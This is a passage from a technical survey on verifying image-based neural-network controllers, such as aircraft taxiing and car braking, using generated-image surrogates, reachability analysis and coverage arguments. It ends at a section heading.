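Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) developed this combination of forward and backward analysis for state-based controllers in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. They run the forward analysis for at least three quarters of the horizon and cover the rest backwards, since a backward step takes more computation. To keep the backward set small, the program first searches the system's whole operating range for a box that contains every state that can lead to an unsafe one. It then repeats the calculation inside each new box until the box stops shrinking.

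Whether to overapproximate or underapproximate the backward set depends on the property being proved. To prove that a system avoids danger, the set must contain every state that might lead there, so it has to be an overapproximation. A proof that the system reaches a goal needs an underapproximation, containing only states certain to reach it, because extra states would make the proof unsound.

| Analysis that decided the cell | Grayscale | Colour |
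|---|---|---|
| Falsification (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis (safe) | 2,208 | 305 |
| Slope adjustment and refinement (safe) | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis (safe) | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis (safe) | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

*Cells out of 10,000, from Akinwande and colleagues.*

On the grayscale problem, Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe and falsified the remaining 3,464. Backward analysis decided more cells than all the other proof methods together, including all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had proved safe. Symbolic analysis contributed only three, which is surprising given how much unrolling had helped before. Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why.

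The work took 1,043 GPU-hours, of which about 880 went to less than 20 per cent of the grid. The program settled the rest of the grid in 160 hours. The 2,669 cells already known to be safe needed fewer than 10 hours.

The colour version had no published results at 20 Hz. The generator that Cai and colleagues released for it made the verification problem too large for an Nvidia H100's memory, so Akinwande and colleagues substituted a much smaller image model of their own. After 550 GPU-hours they had proved 4,677 cells safe, falsified 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved. All but three of the unresolved cells had still to be analysed, so they don't show that the method fails there. If the last fifth of the cells is as slow as it was in grayscale, the full problem will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

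These results have a small gap in soundness. The program computes its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds account for rounding errors. They check for such errors by comparing results with 64-bit calculations, which may catch a problem but does not rule one out.

### What attention layers cost

The colour result also depends on a simpler controller. The released controller estimates distance with an attention layer, the component that distinguishes transformers, and Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network.

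Attention is hard to bound because of the operations it uses. As *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains, an attention layer consists mainly of two matrix multiplications and a function called softmax. In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. Here it must multiply uncertain values by other uncertain values to obtain a set of scores. Softmax then turns each score *s*ᵢ into a weight by dividing its exponential by the sum of all the exponentials:

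*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …).

If two scores each lie between 0 and 1, their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.72. Bounding the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction separately then gives a weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although the true range is 0.27 to 0.73 and no weight can exceed 1. This is the dependency problem again, since the same exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) describes a way to optimise over softmax directly for a given box of scores. The box itself is still loose, because it allows the scores to vary independently even though they all come from the same image.

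Akinwande and colleagues compared verification times on their colour problem by training three distance estimators and spending about 10 GPU-hours on verification with each. They proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, 55 with an attention network of similar size and accuracy, and only 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million parameters, as large as the released network. That is roughly 5 minutes, 11 minutes and an hour per cell. The slowest network to verify was also the most accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres against 38 for the other two.

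Some networks with attention can still be verified. Cai and colleagues had already proved 5,707 cells safe for their transformer version at 10 Hz, where the combined network has 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers. Three-step analysis took 3,609 GPU-hours, about ten times as long as for the convolutional version.

### Choosing which cells to split

Smaller cells give tighter bounds, but halving a cell along every dimension creates four cells to verify when there are two state variables and sixteen when there are four. Much of that work is wasted if only one variable makes the bounds loose.

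Geng and colleagues (December 2025, revised November 2026) distinguish two kinds of unresolved cell in their work on camera models. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no method can prove the whole cell safe or unsafe, and it should be split along the boundary between the two kinds of state. In a loose cell, all the starting states have the same outcome, but the bounds are too wide to prove it.

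They run 1,000 simulations to guess which kind each cell is, then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the safety margin at any starting state and how uncertain that prediction is. If the predicted margin changes sign within a cell, the program treats the cell as mixed and splits it along the variable that changes the margin most. The predictions also determine which cells to verify first. A poor prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because every verdict comes from a sound reachable tube.

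For a loose cell, they use what they call action-guided splitting. The program imagines halving the cell along one variable, simulates a run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the controller's actions:

score = Σ |*a*ₜ − *b*ₜ|,

where *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are the actions at step *t* in the two runs. It does this for every variable and splits along the one with the highest score. A high score means that the two halves lead to different actions, so separating them should narrow the range of actions the verifier has to allow.

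The method was tested on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical for 20 steps. The four state variables are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Each method had 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. Splitting along every variable left 21.88 per cent of the starting set unresolved, and action-guided splitting left 8.18 per cent.

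The cart's speed accounts for much of the difference. It barely affects whether the pole falls within 20 steps, and a single image does not show it, but it changes where the cart will be in later images and therefore what the controller does. Action-guided splitting split on speed in 34 per cent of its splits. A rule that always followed the predicted safety margin did so in only 6 per cent and left 63 per cent of the set unresolved. A rule based on how strongly the current action depends on each variable never split on speed and left 86 per cent unresolved.

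Action-guided splitting had a smaller advantage on other tasks. On two tasks with two state variables, it did about as well as the best alternative. On a braking task with four state variables, where brake strength and base deceleration are also uncertain, it beat the other rules but still left 56 per cent unresolved.

Splitting is worthwhile only if the bounds on each piece are good enough. Geng and colleagues compared interval bounds, linear relaxation and two slower methods on the same ten starting boxes, without splitting.

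| Bounding method | CartPole: width | CartPole: seconds | Braking: width | Braking: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.695 | 0.07 | 1.960 | 0.13 |
| Linear relaxation, faster mode | 0.013 | 0.81 | 0.624 | 1.85 |
| Linear relaxation, full mode (CROWN) | 0.010 | 53 | 0.231 | 98 |
| Star sets (StarV) | 0.010 | 894 | 0.205 | 149 |

*Average width of the bounds on the safety margin, and time per box, from Geng and colleagues.*

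The full mode of linear relaxation traces every neuron's bounds back to the input, which is slow when one layer holds an entire image. The faster mode skips most of that work. Star sets, used here in an approximate version, are flat-sided regions like those Cai and colleagues used for taxiing. On the braking task, the full mode and star sets both gave bounds about a third as wide as the faster mode's. Geng and colleagues still chose the faster mode because a complete analysis needs thousands of boxes, and the other two methods would take too long at a minute or more per box.

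Interval bounds require the least computation, but with them the program processed 132,689 boxes of the CartPole problem and resolved none of the set. With the faster mode of linear relaxation and the same uniform splitting, it processed 14,481 boxes and resolved 73 per cent of the set.

They also measured how much of the padding comes from the images rather than the equations of motion. For each box they computed the ordinary tube, estimated the true tube from 4,096 simulated runs, and computed a third tube using a range of actions sampled on a dense grid in place of the verifier's action bounds. The gap between the ordinary tube and the third is the padding from the generator and controller. Averaged over the boxes for each task, it made up 67 to 78 per cent of the total padding. The share was 36 to 62 per cent for the smallest boxes and 83 to 96 per cent for the largest. Better equations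 of motion would therefore remove little of the padding for the large boxes, where most of the unresolved volume lies.

### What happens between control steps

The analysis so far covers the state only at separate moments, but a real vehicle also has to be safe between them. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is 9.90 metres from the centre line with its nose pointing 5 degrees outwards, and the network estimates both numbers perfectly. The steering rule gives an angle of −9.5 degrees, which the aircraft holds for one second. After half a second it is 10.01 metres out, past the runway's edge, and by the next control step it is back at 9.92 metres. A proof that checks only the control steps would miss that the aircraft left the runway.

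The usual remedy is to enclose the whole motion during each interval. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) bounds the controller's action at the start of each interval, then holds that action fixed and computes a set that contains every state the system passes through until the next interval.

This still assumes that the controller acts at fixed times. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues studied the case where the taxiing controller adjusts the steering continuously, which no finite number of unrolled steps can represent. In each cell, they replaced the combined generator and controller with a linear function of position and heading, plus an uncertainty wide enough to cover the difference from the network's output. Existing tools can propagate this approximation through continuous equations of motion.

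The formula has to hold everywhere the aircraft might go during the interval, but that region is unknown until the analysis is complete. The method therefore starts with a guess based on simulated runs, enlarges it a little, fits the formula there and computes the motion. If the computed set leaves the region, the method enlarges the region and starts again.

A fixed-frequency version of the method, applied to the same system, verified 90 per cent of cells at 1 Hz, 76 per cent at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz. The continuous version verified 84 per cent, so the failure at 100 Hz is due to the analysis and is not evidence against fast steering.

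However, the continuous result is not yet a complete proof, because it is sound only if the uncertainty covers the network's output throughout each region. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used two neural-network verifiers to check this. For about 80 per cent of the cells, the tools timed out, in some cases after 12 hours, or stopped with an error. They confirmed most of the others but found a few where the network's output exceeded the permitted range by about 5 per cent. Unlike padding, a range that is too narrow can make an unsafe cell look safe. After the researchers widened the uncertainty by 10 per cent, the share of verified cells fell only slightly, to 83 per cent, but the tools still could not settle most of the checks.

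## What the generator's inputs stand for

A proof about an image generator covers a range of states and, if the generator has latent variables, a range of latent values. The states are physical quantities, so if the proof covers distances from 20 to 21 metres, an engineer can measure the distance and check whether it is in that range. But if the latent values don't correspond to anything physical, nobody can tell whether the proof also covers driving at dusk.

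Researchers have left the generator's latent inputs as noise, removed them, tied them to physical quantities, or computed the image from the camera's geometry. The choice affects which real conditions a proof covers.

### Noise

In the taxiing problem, images from the same position and heading can differ because of skid marks or the aircraft's distance along the runway. Training a conditional GAN does not ensure that each cause gets its own latent variable, so a single variable may mix several causes.

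It is hard to tell from the ranges of the latents how much the images vary, either. The taxiing generator of Katz and colleagues has two latents between −0.8 and 0.8, while the grayscale braking generator that Cai and colleagues released has four between −0.01 and 0.01. The narrower range does not necessarily mean less varied images, because one generator can produce as much variety from a narrow range as another does from a wide one. The complete result for the grayscale braking problem holds for every image the generator produces from latents in its range, but no one can say which weather or lighting those images represent.

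Noise also limits how much a verifier gains by splitting cells. Each smaller cell of states still comes with the full range of latents, so the set of possible images eventually stops shrinking. Geng and colleagues saw this on CartPole, the pole-balancing task. When a GAN simulated the camera, the reachable tubes stayed wide even for boxes only 1 per cent as wide as the starting set.

### One image for each state

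Geng and colleagues therefore removed the latents. Their deterministic world model is a decoder, a network that expands a few numbers into an image. It takes the two state variables that affect the view, such as the cart's position and the pole's angle, and generates a single 96-by-96-pixel image.

They trained it with two losses. The first compares the generated image with the real one pixel by pixel, giving more weight to pixels that affect the controller. To find those pixels, the program slides a blank patch across the real image and records how much the action changes at each position. A pixel's score is the average change over all the patches that cover it. For example, if two patches cover a pixel and change the action by 0.3 and 0.1, its score is 0.2. The program rescales the scores in each image to values *ψ* between 0 and 1, and gives each pixel the weight

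*w* = *w*_low + (*w*_high − *w*_low) *ψ*.

An error in the background then adds little to the loss, and an error in the pole adds a lot.

The second is the control-consistency loss. If *I* is the real image, *Î* the generated one and *C* the controller, it is

(*C*(*Î*) − *C*(*I*))²,

the squared difference between the two actions. The total is the pixel loss plus *λ* times the control loss, with *λ* = 0.1 in the main experiments. The control loss would not be enough alone, because many different images lead to the same action.

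Geng and colleagues compared this model with a conditional GAN that had two latents and with a version of their own model trained only on the pixel loss. Besides CartPole and braking, they used MountainCar, in which a car must climb a hill, and a swinging pendulum. They measured how much the controller's actions differed between real and generated images, and the robustness interval, which is the range of safety margins that the verifier cannot rule out.

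| Task | Action error: GAN | Pixel loss only | Both losses | Interval width: GAN | Pixel loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.963 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.018 | 0.322 | 0.181 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 1.533 | 0.812 | 0.793 |
| Braking | 0.123 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 1.832 | 0.568 | 0.477 |

*Averages from Geng and colleagues. The last two columns of each group are versions of the deterministic model.*

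The full model's intervals are 1.9 to 69 times narrower than the GAN's, mostly because the latents were removed. The control loss mainly improves the actions. On MountainCar it cut the action error from 0.248 to 0.018, even though the pixel error rose slightly. Evidently, an image can closely match the real one in its pixels and still produce the wrong action. The gap between the simulated and real trajectories also fell, from 3.05 to 0.07 per cent of the state range.

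The improvement was smaller for braking. The action error was about a fifth of the GAN's, but the trajectories differed from the real ones by 4.45 per cent of the state range, compared with 5.26 per cent with the GAN.

The comparison also depends on Geng and colleagues' definition of the camera as a function of the state alone. Under that definition, any variety that the GAN's latents add is spurious, and removing it loses nothing. On a real road, removing the latents would narrow the intervals partly by leaving out images that the camera does produce. A decoder that receives only the distance to an obstacle draws one image for each distance, whether it is noon or dusk, so a proof about it does not cover a range of weather or lighting. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may struggle with large lighting variations and cluttered backgrounds.

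### Fitting the image model to the controller under test

Both losses use the controller that the model will later help to verify. There is a good argument for this apparently circular choice. The camera affects the vehicle only through the controller's actions, so a generated image that produces the right action moves the vehicle correctly, even if its sky is wrong.

The target of the control loss is the controller's response to the real image, including any mistakes, so the loss does not favour safe behaviour. If the controller fails to brake for an obstacle in a real image, the loss pushes the decoder towards an image on which the controller also fails to brake.

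The decoder may learn to generate images that lead to the right actions but don't resemble the scene. Geng and colleagues tested this by raising *λ*. On MountainCar, raising it from 1 to 100 lowered the action error only from 0.016 to 0.013, but more than quadrupled the pixel error. At *λ* = 100, they write, the model "fits the given controller rather than the camera". An image that no longer resembles the scene may still give the right action at the training states, but there is less reason to trust it at the states in between. With *λ* between 0.1 and 1, the pixel error stayed within 1.8 times its value without the control loss.

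A model fitted this way is also tied to one controller. A retrained controller may respond to parts of the image that had a low weight before, so engineers would have to refit and retest the image model. They also could not use it to compare two controllers fairly.

For the controller it was fitted to, the result is not much weaker, as long as the action error is also small on images not used in training. Geng and colleagues measured the error on such images, but an average error does not bound the worst one.

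### The height of the sun as an input

Akinwande and colleagues kept the latents and gave them a physical meaning. Their stochastic world model generates an image from a state *s* and latents *z*, and "stochastic" refers to the variation that the latents add. The colour version of the braking problem has one latent, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over that range covers every height of the sun as the model renders it, but it does not cover rain.

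The decoder turns the state into 32 small grids of 4 by 4 numbers, called feature maps. Three further stages each double the height and width, which leads to an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The sun's altitude enters near the end, through an operation called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. For a value *h* in a feature map, it computes

*h*′ = (1 + *γ*(*z*)) *h* + *β*(*z*),

where *γ* and *β* are a multiple of the latent plus a constant. If *h* is 0.4, *γ* is 0.5 and *β* is −0.1, the new value is 0.5. Each feature map has its own *γ* and *β*, which are the same at every pixel. The model applies this operation to the last set of feature maps and again to the image, just before a final function limits the pixel values. Both *γ* and *β* start at zero, so training begins with a decoder that ignores the sun.

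This design ties the layout of the scene to the state. A change in the sun's altitude can brighten the road, but it cannot move the parked car. The design also limits what the latent can express. The last stage has eight feature maps, and the latent changes only their strength and overall level, so the model would have to imitate a lengthening shadow by fading fixed patterns in and out.

Akinwande and colleagues built their model from operations that verifiers can bound well. One is batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers to keep training stable. After training, it is just a fixed scaling and shift. Some other rescaling methods divide by a standard deviation computed from the current input, and verifiers bound that division loosely.

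The product *γ*(*z*)*h* is harder, because both factors are uncertain. The verifier encloses it between linear functions with a standard technique, the McCormick relaxation. Suppose *γ* lies between 0 and 0.5, and *h* between 2 and 4. Neither *γ* nor *h* − 2 can be negative, so their product cannot be either, which gives *γh* ≥ 2*γ*. The same reasoning with the other limits gives

*γh* ≥ 4*γ* + 0.5*h* − 2, *γh* ≤ 4*γ* and *γh* ≤ 2*γ* + 0.5*h* − 1.

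Attention layers multiply uncertain values too, but this model does so in only two places and has no softmax.

To collect training images, Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames over 240 drives in the CARLA driving simulator. They chose a new sun altitude for each drive and kept it fixed throughout. The training loss combines the pixel error with structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. The controller drove the car during the recordings, but the loss doesn't include its responses to the images. Training took about 30 seconds on one GPU.

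| Problem | Image model | Parameters | Pixel error (RMSE) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Large GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small GAN copied from a large one | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, largest | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
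| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

*Results on test images, from Akinwande and colleagues.*

On the colour problem, the world model scores 0.823 for SSIM against the GAN's 0.489, with about 130 times fewer parameters. Some of that gap comes from the test setup. The world model received the true sun altitude of each test frame, while the GAN's latents stayed at the middle of their range. The world model had also trained on drives from the same recording campaign, whereas the GAN's training images are unpublished and may show different conditions. The world model's training loss also included SSIM, one of the two scores in the test.

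The taxiing comparison is fairer to the GANs, because all the models trained on the same runway images. The small GAN had an advantage, since the large GAN it copies had trained on the test images. Both GANs still scored lower than a world model with 50,000 parameters. However, the taxiing and grayscale world models have no physical latent, so only the colour problem tests the idea of using the sun's altitude.

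All these scores compare images, and the MountainCar results show that images with good scores can still lead to poor actions. Akinwande and colleagues did not tune their model to the controller, which avoids the circularity of a control loss, but its training does not penalise wrong actions either.

### Conditions that last

As in the taxiing proof, the latent can change freely from step to step, so the verifier must cover cases where the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith in a twentieth of a second, even though the real sun barely moves while a car brakes.

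This is sound, because a constant sun is one of the sequences that the proof covers. How much precision it loses depends on how the vehicle responds. Imagine a vehicle at distance *x* from a line, whose camera gives an estimate that is wrong by *e*. The light determines *e*, which lies between −1 and 1 metre. If the controller corrects half the estimated distance at each step, then

*x*′ = *x* − 0.5(*x* + *e*) = 0.5*x* − 0.5*e*.

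A vehicle that starts on the line stays within 1 metre of it, whether the error *e* is constant or changes at every step. A constant error is already the worst case, so letting the sun vary freely doesn't increase the maximum distance from the line.

Now suppose the controller overcorrects, by 1.5 times the estimated distance. Then

*x*′ = −0.5*x* − 1.5*e*.

With a constant error of 1 metre, the vehicle swings out to 1.5 metres from the line and settles 1 metre from it. If the error can change sign at every step, each correction can add to the last, and the vehicle's distance from the line can approach 3 metres. If the road's edge is 2 metres from the line, the vehicle is safe under any constant light, but a verifier that allows the error to change at every step cannot prove this.

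One remedy is to treat the sun's altitude as an extra state variable that never changes, and divide its range into slices. Within a slice from 40 to 50 degrees, the latent could still vary at every step, but only within those 10 degrees. Covering the full range would take nine such slices and nine times as many cells. Geng and colleagues already treat brake strength and base deceleration this way in their braking task.

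### Regions labelled by steering command

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) tried to interpret the latents after training. They used a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder whose training also keeps the latents close to a chosen probability distribution, so that similar images tend to have similar latents. It compressed each 80-by-64-pixel image from a simulated car on a track to eight latents.

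Parameshwaran and Wang label each image's point in the latent space with its steering command, rather than naming individual latent variables. They gather the points for, say, right turns, leave out those far from the average, and find the smallest convex region containing the rest. They then enlarge the region slightly, connect the decoder to the controller, and use a verifier to check whether the controller steers right for every point in the region.

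Parameshwaran and Wang tested two controllers this way, a small one called NvidiaNet and a larger one called ResNet18. Both passed all five requirements on ordinary images, and each check took less than a second, compared with 3 to 5 seconds when verifying the same controllers directly on pixels. To cover changes in brightness, they trained new autoencoders on a mixture of original and altered images. With brightness between 80 and 120 per cent of the original, NvidiaNet failed only the requirement to keep moderate positive steering commands within their range. ResNet18 passed everything up to a range of 60 to 140 per cent, but failed two requirements at 50 to 150 per cent.

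A region in this latent space therefore stands for "images that call for a right turn". That is easier to interpret than noise, but it relies on several assumptions. A point halfway between two right-turn images must decode to another right-turn image, which training encourages but cannot guarantee. The method also assumes that reconstructing an image changes the controller's action by at most a small amount, ideally about 1 per cent.

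Another problem is that the labels come from steering commands recorded by the simulator's autopilot, while the formal definition of a region uses the controller's own output. Under that definition, if the controller misread a right-turn image as a left turn, the image would join the left-turn region and the misreading would count as correct.

The latents are also not linked to the car's position, so the method cannot follow the car from one image to the next. It checks single decisions, and Parameshwaran and Wang leave reachability analysis to future work.

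### Working out the image from geometry

If a scene is simple enough, an engineer can calculate the image instead of training a model to generate it. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) did this for a robot with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The method divides the workspace into regions where each reading is a weighted sum of the robot's coordinates plus a constant, a form that a verifier can handle exactly.

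Cameras are harder because of perspective. An ideal pinhole camera shows a point that is *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead at a distance from the image centre proportional to *X*/*Z*, and a ReLU network cannot divide one input by another exactly. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) avoids this problem for an aircraft landing on a runway. It describes the aircraft by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the image, instead of by its height, distance and pitch. The division is then part of the change of coordinates, outside the network.

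The network still has to work out which pixels a runway edge crosses. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, which comes down to comparing signs. For two numbers *a* and *b*, the expression

|*a* + *b*| − |*a*| − |*b*|

is zero if they have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. Since |*a*| is the sum of two ReLUs, one applied to *a* and one to −*a*, a network can compute this with weights set by hand. It needs 68 neurons per pixel for each edge, or about 35,000 for two edges and an image of 16 by 16 pixels. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the network produces the same images as the pinhole camera. Strictly, it also needs a final threshold, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously and cannot jump from 0 to 1 when a line enters a pixel.

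Here a range of inputs describes a range of aircraft positions and angles, and the model uses no training data. But the scene has to be extremely simple. It consists of two lines on blank ground, every pixel is either black or white, and the aircraft always points along the runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the model's lack of image noise as a limitation. Even with such a simple scene, the verifier took an average of 76 seconds for each region it checked, and the state space had 4,096 regions.

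Estornell and colleagues handle more complicated images by bounding each moving part of the scene separately. For a double pendulum in colour, the method took 2.3 seconds per time step at 10 by 10 pixels and 26 seconds at 100 by 100. The bounds were also looser at the highest resolution, though this may not be due to the images alone, because each resolution had its own controller.

In 2023, Habeeb and colleagues published another geometric method in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. Geng and colleagues judge that such methods work well in structured settings, such as runway landing and lane keeping, but poorly elsewhere.

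Another method, by Habeeb and colleagues (2024), works on scenes made of triangles, a common format in computer graphics. According to *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the method bounds the colour and depth each triangle can contribute to a pixel over a range of camera positions, then merges the triangles by depth. It lets the camera move but not turn, which would rule out the taxiing problem, where the heading is one of the two state variables.

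### Bounding the view of a reconstructed scene

Li and colleagues let the camera turn as well, and their scenes can come from photographs of real places. They use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs. Fitting the blobs to photographs gives a three-dimensional model that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. For a range of camera positions and angles, their program computes the lowest and highest values for each pixel, and they prove that every image the model can produce from that range stays within these limits.

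Most steps in drawing a splat scene are easy to bound, but sorting the blobs by depth is not. A small camera movement can change which of two overlapping blobs is in front. If a red, a green and a blue blob could each be in front, a simple bound counts all three at full strength and the pixel may turn white. Li and colleagues avoid sorting by comparing the blobs in pairs. If blob *i* has opacity *a*ᵢ, colour *c*ᵢ and depth *d*ᵢ, the colour of the pixel is

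Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *c*ᵢ Πⱼ (1 − *a*ⱼ [*d*ᵢ > *d*ⱼ]),

where the bracket equals 1 if blob *j* is in front of blob *i*, and 0 otherwise. This gives the same image as sorting but tighter bounds. In a test with three blobs, the upper limit for red at one pixel fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value among sampled images was 0.574.

The bounds are much looser for realistic scenes. Li and colleagues measure the average distance between the upper and lower colour limits, which is 0 for an exact image and 1.73 if every pixel could be anything from black to white. For a garden scene and a small sideways range of camera positions, the average was 1.10, while sampled images varied by 0.08. For a model of an airport with 878,000 blobs, the average was 0.64, while sampled images varied by 0.07. Dividing the range of positions into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes longer. In a scene with pine trees,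 going from 100 parts to 200 lowered the average from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the computing time from 48 minutes to 82.

The inputs can describe changes in the scene as well as movements of the camera. In one test, Li and colleagues let two trees move by up to a metre, and in others they varied the trees' colour and transparency. The range of inputs then describes a condition that anyone can check, such as whether the trees stand within a metre of a given position.

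The blobs are still fitted to images, so the guarantee applies to the reconstruction, not the place it depicts. To cover rain, an engineer would have to work out how rain changes the blobs and add those changes to the range of inputs.

Li and colleagues leave closed-loop verification to future work, and computing time is one obstacle. Bounding one airport view at 160 by 160 pixels took 20 minutes. At that rate, bounding a single view for each of the 16,384 cells in the taxiing grid would take more than seven months, not counting the analysis of the controller.

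## Whether a proof about the generator holds for the real camera

A surrogate proof shows that a vehicle is safe when a generator produces its images. Showing that the vehicle is also safe with its real camera requires a further argument, part of which remains unproved for learned generators.

### The argument in three premises

1. The surrogate system is safe from every starting state in a given set.
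2. In every state the vehicle can reach, each image its camera might record leads to an action that the surrogate also allows in that state.
3. The equations of motion describe the vehicle correctly.

If all three are true, the real system is safe when it starts from any state in the set. If the real system and the surrogate system start in the same state, some latent value makes the surrogate produce the same action that the controller takes in response to the real camera image. The equations of motion then take both systems to the same next state. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the surrogate can reach every state on the real path. The proof has shown that all the states the surrogate can reach are safe.

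The premise about actions, or coverage premise, carries most of the weight. If *h*(*s*, *ξ*) is the real image in state *s* under conditions *ξ*, *G*(*z*, *s*) the generated one and *C* the controller, the premise is that for every *s* and *ξ* there is some latent value *z* with

*C*(*h*(*s*, *ξ*)) = *C*(*G*(*z*, *s*)).

The argument uses a new *z* at every step, so it relies on the latents being free to change. Holding the sun's altitude constant during a run rules out impossible jumps and gives tighter bounds, but it requires the stronger premise that a single altitude can reproduce the controller's actions throughout a real run.

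The premise allows the two images to look different, because only the controller's action affects the vehicle. Geng and colleagues assume this when they fit their camera model.

The padding in the verifier's bounds makes the premise easier to satisfy. In the taxiing example, the verifier bounded the steering angle between −7.5 and −5 degrees for one cell. If the generated images actually lead only to angles between −7 and −5.5 degrees, the proof still covers a real image that leads to −7.3 degrees. A tighter analysis proves more cells safe but leaves less room for the generator's errors.

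A model without latents leaves the least margin for error because it allows exactly one action in each state. Any difference between the controller's responses to the real and generated images therefore violates the premise, and Geng and colleagues measured an average difference of 0.014 on CartPole. The padding in each cell may absorb errors of that size, but nobody has shown that it always does.

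None of the generator studies proves the coverage premise. Cai and colleagues write that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, and they define their task as verifying the surrogate system instead of the actual one. The evidence for the premise comes from samples. Katz and colleagues compared the taxiing network's estimates on real and generated images and found them similarly noisy. They also simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions with each kind of image. All runs stayed on the runway and ended near its centre, which is encouraging but leaves most states and images untested.

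The "real" images in these comparisons come from a flight simulator. Akinwande and colleagues also trained and tested their world models only on simulated frames. Even a perfect match between generated and simulated images would not show that the simulator's images resemble those from a camera on a road. Computing the images from geometry does not remove this gap, and Estornell and colleagues say their method would need further guarantees before anyone could apply it outside simulation.

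The premise about motion is also idealised. The formal definition Akinwande and colleagues use allows for a disturbance at every step, such as a gust of wind, but they set it to zero in both case studies. Their braking controller also receives the car's exact speed, so the proof does not cover a speedometer that reads slightly low.

### Extra images and missing images

A generator can produce images that the camera would never record, such as a runway with a smeared centre line. The verifier must still account for the controller's response to these images, so it may fail to prove that a safe cell is safe. A generator can also omit images that the camera does record. The verifier does not check the controller's response to those, so it may prove a cell safe even though the real aircraft leaves the runway when it starts there.

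A false alarm shows up as an unresolved cell, but a false proof looks like any other proof. Missing images can even make the results look better, as with mode collapse, so the number of cells proved safe is a poor way to choose between two generators.

For cells that the program marks as unsafe, the risk is that a collision in the surrogate system depends on images the real camera can't record. Such a collision doesn't show that the real car is unsafe. An engineer can check for this by replaying the run with the real camera. Akinwande and colleagues cite research in which failures found in a world model also occurred in the real system. This is a good reason to use surrogates to search for failures, but it isn't evidence that safety proofs carry over to the real system, because no single run can confirm a safety proof.

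Katz and colleagues had to weigh the two errors against each other. They had trained their generator with two latent variables, each between −1 and 1. They found in their first verification results that values near the ends of this range often produced images with artifacts, so they narrowed it to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36 per cent of the original latent space.

If the discarded values produced only artifacts, the change prevents false alarms without widening the coverage gap. If some of them also produced realistic runways that no remaining value can reproduce, the gap widens. The bounds get narrower in both cases, so the verification results can't be used to tell which one occurred. Katz and colleagues therefore separately measured how well the generator reproduces real images, and found that it did not do significantly worse with the narrower range.

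The latent ranges can depend on the verifier's capacity as well as on the camera. Cai and colleagues list wider latent ranges among the extensions that will require more scalable verification. If an engineer chooses a range because the verifier can handle it, there is no particular reason to expect it to match the variety of real images.

### Recall

The measure that Katz and colleagues used is recall, the share of real images that the generator can reproduce. An exact match is too much to ask, since every pixel would have to agree to many decimal places, so they count near matches. For each training image *o*ᵢ, taken in state *s*ᵢ, they look for the most similar image the generator can draw in that state:

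*r*ᵢ = the minimum over *z* of ‖*G*(*z*, *s*ᵢ) − *o*ᵢ‖.

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Recall is the fraction of training images whose *r*ᵢ is at most a chosen threshold *r*_max. For example, if four images have distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.3, recall is 25 per cent at a threshold of 0.3 and 75 per cent at a threshold of 1.

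The minimum is hard to find because the distance can rise and fall many times across the latent range, so a search that always moves downhill may stop at a poor match. Katz and colleagues instead used a neural-network verifier, which bounds the distance over whole regions of the latent range and discards those that cannot contain the best match. This finds the true minimum to within a small tolerance.

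The paper uses recall to compare two small generators. One was trained to copy a larger network. The other was trained against a discriminator and suffered mode collapse, so it drew only the stretches of runway between the painted dashes of the centre line. Its recall distances were larger, and its worst match was missing large parts of a dash. The copied generator's worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle, in a state near the limit of the range. Recall suits this kind of comparison, and it correctly identified the generator that left out part of the runway.

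### Why a similar image can lead to a different action

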